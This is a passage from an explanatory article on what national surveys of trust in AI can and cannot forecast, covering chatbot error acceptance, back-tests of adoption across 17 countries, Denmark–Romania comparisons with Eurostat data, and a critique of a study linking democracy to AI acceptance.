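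After a model update, doctors should grade a new sample of answers even if nothing else has changed. The company should also rerun the behavioural test if the update changes the chatbot's tone, its citations or the kinds of mistakes it makes. Suppose an update cuts the error rate in the low-trust market from 12% to 4%, but the remaining errors are subtler, so people accept 60% of them instead of 35%. Accepted errors fall from 42 to 24 per 1,000 answers. An analyst who checked only the error rate would expect a fall to 14, by assuming that people still accept 35% of errors. Looking only at the share accepted would make the update seem to have made the product more dangerous.

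### Where trust surveys still help

The formula counts only answers that people ask for. Someone who refuses to use the chatbot accepts none of its errors but also gets none of its help. A trust survey can include such people, while a pilot with volunteers will not.

A trust survey can also suggest why people refuse to use a company's chatbot. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, more people were willing to share information with healthcare AI than to rely on its output. If most people in a country are unwilling to share their data, the company should work on privacy there. If they are willing to share data but not to rely on the answers, it should publish how accurate the chatbot is in their language. Neither conclusion requires comparing scores across countries, although a few follow-up interviews would make both more reliable.

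Surveys can also help correct a pilot's results. People who volunteer to test a chatbot probably trust AI more than other people do. Suppose 80% of the volunteers are willing to trust AI, compared with 50% of the country's adults, and that trusting people accept 40% of wrong answers while others accept 20%. The pilot would find that people accept 36% of wrong answers, but the figure for all adults would be 30%. If the company asks its volunteers the same questions as the survey, it can reweight its results to match the country's adults. Whether it should do so depends on who will use the product. If a clinic makes every patient consult the chatbot, 30% is the better estimate, but if people choose whether to download it, the users may resemble the volunteers and 36% may be closer.

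## What trust surveys can forecast for policy

Governments want to use trust surveys to forecast how a whole country will respond to AI. A ministry that sees low trust may expect few people to use AI, complaints about a public chatbot, or demands for strict laws. A trust score could help with one of these forecasts and be useless for another.

| Forecast | What the score would have to predict | Has anyone checked? |
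| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | How many people and organisations will use AI | In part, and the results conflict |
| Acceptance of government use | Whether people will use, avoid or challenge an AI system run by a public office | Only against other survey answers |
| Demand for regulation | Whether people will support a particular law | Only against other survey answers |
| Harm from misuse or overreliance | How many wrong outputs people will accept, and what damage follows | No study has compared enough countries |

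### Two years in which trust fell and use rose

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again with new samples in 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Meanwhile, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, and the share who said their organisation used it rose from 34% to 71%. A forecast that assumed use would follow trust would have wrongly predicted a fall in use.

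Yet among individuals in 2024, trust and use had a correlation of .48. If both follow a bell curve, someone with above-median trust had about a 66% chance of above-median use. This is compatible with the trend, because the correlation compares people with each other at one time, while the trend compares averages at two times. Here is an invented example:

| | Trust in 2022 | Uses per month in 2022 | Trust in 2024 | Uses per month in 2024 |
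| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marta | 5 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Her brother | 4 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Her neighbour | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

In both years, the more trusting of the three people use AI more. In 2024, all three trust AI less than before but use it more, perhaps because a good chatbot became free or their employers installed one.

The real figures have other possible explanations too. The trust trend covers all adults, while the trend in use at work covers only employees. The work trend also counts any use, so a sceptic who tries a chatbot twice a year raises it as much as a daily user does. And the .48 pools people from all 47 countries, so some of it may reflect differences between countries.

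The Melbourne/KPMG team doesn't seem to have published a later wave. More recent evidence from Australia is thin but shows the same combination of distrust and use. ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) reports that concerns about personal data still deter some people from using the technology. Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand* reports growing distrust of AI brands such as OpenAI, which is not quite the same as distrust of AI.

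### A back-test on 17 countries

A back-test applies a forecasting method to the past, to see whether it would have worked. Nobody seems to have published one for these trust scores, but the appendix by Gillespie and colleagues contains enough numbers for a simple version. Each row of this table shows how well one piece of information would have predicted employees' use of AI across the 17 countries:

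| Information | Correlation with use in 2024 | Correlation with growth in use, 2022 to 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willingness to rely on AI in 2022 | .89 | −.29 |
| Employees' use of AI in 2022 | .91 | −.65 |

Countries' willingness to rely on AI in 2022 predicted very well which of them would report the most use two years later, but no better than their existing use did. It predicted growth in use poorly. Use grew fastest in countries that started low, such as the United States (from 37% to 66%), partly because countries that started high, such as India at 89%, had little room to grow.

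Changes in trust did not help predict growth in use either, as the correlation between the two was .01. Average willingness to rely on AI stayed the same in both South Korea and Finland, but employees' use rose by 16 points in South Korea and by 1 point in Finland.

Trust may still add something to a forecast that already includes past use. Among countries with the same use in 2022, one extra point of willingness on the seven-point scale went with about 12 percentage points more use in 2024 (95% interval: 2 to 22). But the strength of this evidence depends a lot on Finland, which had the lowest willingness and almost no growth in use. Without Finland, the estimate is still about 12, but the interval runs from −6 to 29, which includes zero.

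### Use measured outside the survey

The back-test takes both trust and use from people's answers to the same questionnaire, a weakness that more survey waves wouldn't fix. Gillespie and colleagues warn in an endnote that finding out which countries lead in adoption requires a different method from a survey of public attitudes.

Denmark and Romania show how much the choice of measure matters. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust*, compared the two because Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found the highest use of generative AI in Denmark and the lowest in Romania:

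| | Denmark | Romania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust in AI (Melbourne/KPMG, 1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Use AI at least every few months (Melbourne/KPMG) | 57% | 62% |
| Used generative AI in the past three months (Eurostat) | 48.4% | 17.8% |

A forecast of AI use based on trust would have been right by the survey's own measure of use and badly wrong by Eurostat's. Eurostat's measure is narrower because it covers only generative AI. The samples also differ. In Romania, 56% of the Melbourne/KPMG respondents had a degree, and Eurostat found that 42.7% of highly educated Romanians aged 25 to 64 used generative AI, compared with 11.9% of those with a medium level of education.

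If we apply Eurostat's rates to the education levels in the Romanian sample, use comes to about 29%. So the extra graduates explain some of the gap between 17.8% and 62%, but most of it must come from the question wording, or from online panels attracting people who are unusually comfortable online. For policy on the whole population, Eurostat's figure is the better target.

Lucau and colleagues think differences in digital skills and in opportunities to use AI at work or in education fit the gap between the two countries better than trust does. A comparison of two countries can't establish this, but larger studies make it plausible. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) predicted adoption from exposure, an estimate of how much of a country's work AI could affect. Exposure alone accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in per-person use of Anthropic's Claude (on a log scale) and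 61% of the variation in Microsoft's estimates of how many working-age people use generative AI.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) examined the use of generative AI at work in 35 European countries. In all but three countries, people in occupations more exposed to generative AI used it more. Romania was one of the exceptions. The link between exposure and use was much stronger in countries where more people use a computer almost all day (r = .88).

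Trust may still play a role, but these results mean that a forecaster who has only a trust score lacks information that probably matters more.

### Government use and regulation

Trust in AI can be a misleading guide to whether people will accept their government's use of it. Romanians trust AI slightly more than Danes do, but only about 43% of Romanians have at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with about 71% of Danes. Lucau and colleagues read these figures from a chart. A minister who looked only at trust in AI might expect Romanians to accept an AI system in the tax office more readily than Danes would.

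People's comfort with AI also depends on the kind of decision. In a Danish survey that Lucau and colleagues cite, 40% of people were comfortable with AI recommendations in job applications and customer service, but only 15% in law and public case handling.

Across the 47 countries, individuals' trust in AI correlated at .70 with their acceptance of it. That is high, but people gave both answers in the same questionnaire, and the acceptance question wasn't about a particular government service. To test whether surveys predict behavior, researchers would need to compare survey answers with what people do after a public office introduces an AI system, such as whether they use it, ask for a human instead, or appeal against its decisions.

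Demand for AI regulation didn't change when trust fell. In the 17 countries, 71% of people said regulation was needed in both 2022 and 2024, although willingness to rely on AI fell by nine points over that period.

Between countries, the extremes look more as one would expect. Agreement that regulation is needed is highest in Finland (86%), where trust is lowest, and lowest in India (48%), where trust is near the top. But trust doesn't help much in predicting support for regulation in other countries. Danes and Romanians are about equally likely to say regulation is needed (71% and 70%), and Spaniards are among the most trusting people in the advanced economies but also among the most supportive of regulation.

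Even answers to a direct question about regulation don't show how people will react once a law restricts a product they use. People can agree that "regulation of AI is needed" without committing to a particular law. In the 2024 survey, 83% of people weren't aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. People in EU countries were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to know of such rules or to think them adequate, although the EU AI Act had formally entered into force by then. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the Act's obligations had not yet begun to apply.

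Forecasts of harm have even less support, because no experiment has compared trust with overreliance in enough countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that about two in five people had experienced or observed negative outcomes from AI. But that figure includes harms such as job loss and cybersecurity problems, which can happen to people who never accept a wrong answer from AI.

### Whether "AI" meant the same thing in 2022

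Comparing a country with its own past avoids many of the problems of comparing it with other countries. If a translator chose a mild word for "trust" and the survey uses it in every wave, the mistake cancels out:

change in average answer = change in trust + change in the shift from the question.

The last term is zero only if the question works the same way in both waves. This is measurement invariance over time, which researchers can test just as they test invariance across countries.

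That test is worth running here because people's idea of AI may have changed between surveys. Someone asked about "AI systems" in 2022 might have pictured a voice assistant or a factory robot, while in 2024 she might have pictured a chatbot that had recently given her false information. If she reported less trust in 2024, it could be because she trusts chatbots less than voice assistants, even if her opinion of both has stayed the same. This doesn't matter if a government only wants to know how people feel about whatever they now call AI, but it does if the government concludes that experience has made people more sceptical of the same technology.

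Gillespie and colleagues left the generative AI version of the questions out of the trend because they had asked it only in 2024, which removed one obvious problem. The trend still combines answers about AI in general, healthcare AI and AI in human resources, and the team could learn more by reporting these separately. The survey describes what healthcare AI does, so the meaning of that term should have changed less than the meaning of "AI in general". If trust fell equally for both, a change in meaning would be a less likely explanation for the fall.

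Some measures also changed between the waves. Where the team had added or removed items, it recalculated the scores using only the items that were the same or similar in both years. The question about whether employees' organisations used AI changed more. In 2022 employees could answer yes, no or don't know. In 2024 they rated how much their organisation used AI, from "not at all" to "to a very large extent", and the team counted any answer above "not at all" as use.

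An employee who answered "don't know" in 2022 might choose a low positive rating in 2024, even if nothing at her workplace has changed. If a fifth of employees did this, the new wording would account for more than half of the 37-point rise. Use by organisations surely increased, but the rise from 34% to 71% is a poor basis for forecasting how fast use will grow. In the next wave, the team could give the old question to a random half of employees and the new one to the rest to measure the effect of the wording.

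### Democracy and acceptance of AI

Researchers have already begun to draw political conclusions from the country scores. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined the Melbourne/KPMG averages for 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. They fitted the model

average score = a + b × democracy + controls + error.

A negative b means that people in more democratic countries report less trust or acceptance. The researchers estimated b with four sets of controls:

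| Controls | Acceptance (1 to 5) | Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Demographics and income | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| All of these | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

With all the controls, a country that scores 8 for democracy would be about a third of a point lower on perceived trustworthiness than one that scores 3. The association with trust is no longer statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says that the association persists for all three outcomes. The full model estimates 12 numbers from 47 countries, about four countries per number. Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge that the small sample limits how many controls they can use, and that their results are correlations, not causal effects.

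The negative relation mostly held when the analysis used two other democracy indices, replaced the 2024 democracy scores with those from 2017, or left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. These checks are sensible, but they change only the measure of democracy or the set of countries. Because the survey scores stay the same, the checks don't test whether an answer of 5 means the same thing in Egypt as in Denmark.

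If the scores aren't comparable, the model estimates

b = real relation + change in the shift per point of democracy.

Suppose that people in less democratic countries are more reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes, even in an online survey. If this raised their answers about trustworthiness by 0.068 for each point by which their country is less democratic, it would produce the whole result in the full model without any real relation. Between a country that scores 3 and one that scores 8, that is a shift of 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, which is quite possible. (A shift in the opposite direction would hide part of a real relation, so the true one could also be stronger.)

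The controls for AI literacy may remove some of this bias by accident. They come from the same questionnaire, where people rate their own knowledge and skill and report whether they have had training. Adding them cuts the coefficient for trust from −0.179 to −0.051. Perhaps people in less democratic countries trust AI more because they know more about it, or they rate both their own knowledge and AI more highly. The country averages can't separate these explanations.

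The hypothesis deserves a better test. Researchers with the individual answers could recalculate trust and perceived trustworthiness using alignment, then refit the same model. They couldn't do this for acceptance, which was measured with a single question. Kiss and Rosa-García also cite a study of 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in flawed democracies had more positive attitudes to AI than people in full democracies, but the two groups didn't differ on a specific measure of trust in AI. This supports the result for attitudes more than the result for trust.

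Until someone runs such a test, a policymaker can say that people in less democratic countries report more acceptance of AI. It would be a mistake to forecast that a country will accept AI more readily if it becomes less democratic, or that the government of a less democratic country can introduce AI without resistance.

### The case for using the surveys

Despite their many problems, trust surveys contain useful information. The main differences between countries are large and stable. India, China, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore were the five countries most willing to rely on AI in 2022 and again in 2024, when the samples were new. Across all 17 countries, the two years' averages had a correlation of .92. A bad translation could produce equally stable results, but other organisations, with their own questions and translations, also find more positive attitudes in emerging economies.

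A general habit of agreeing can't easily explain the pattern either. Such a habit would also raise agreement that AI regulation is needed, but Indians agree with this less than people in any other country in the survey. Nigerians, the most trusting, rate the risks of AI slightly lower than Finns do (3.2 against 3.4 out of 5). A wish to appear modern could still produce these answers, since it would raise trust and lower worry. But the simplest explanation for the largest gaps is that people in these countries feel differently about AI.

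Attitudes also matter politically, even when they don't match behaviour. A voter who uses a chatbot every day can still support a party that promises to restrict it, and politicians read polls. A minister who wants to know whether a proposal will be popular next month needs to forecast attitudes, so it doesn't matter that they predict behaviour poorly. But her survey should ask about the proposal itself, because people's general trust in AI is weak evidence of whether they want a human to review their benefit claims.

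### Rules for a careful forecast

A forecaster can avoid most of the mistakes above with a few habits:

1. **Choose the closest question.** For a government service, use confidence in the government or, better, a question about that service. Use trust in AI only if nothing closer exists.
2. **Use changes within a country.** Check first that the wording and the sampling stayed the same. Small changes may be chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 and about 1,000 people answered in each wave, a change in a country's average has a margin of error of about 0.13 points, so the drop of 0.1 in Estonia may mean nothing.
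3. **Report bands.** In the back-test, employees' use in 2022 predicted their use in 2024 with a typical error of about 6 points. A forecast for a single country would need a 95% range of roughly 14 points either way, even if the next two years resembled the last two.
4. **Back-test on earlier waves.** Compare the method with a simple alternative, such as predicting from past use alone. If adding trust doesn't reduce the error in countries that the forecaster left out when building the model, there is no reason to include it.
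5. **Add behavioural data.** Official surveys of use, such as Eurostat's, cover people who never join online panels, although they too rely on what people report. Company logs record actual use, but only of that company's products, and OpenAI publishes countries' ranks instead of their rates.

The second and fourth rules are impossible to follow in many places. Spain and Malaysia, the markets of the company with the chatbot, were not among the 17 countries, so neither has a trend in this survey. A government without a trend can start its own series by asking the same few questions every year. It can also record beforehand what it expects people to do. For an AI system in a benefits office, the government might forecast that 30% to 45% of applicants will ask for a human, then count how many do.
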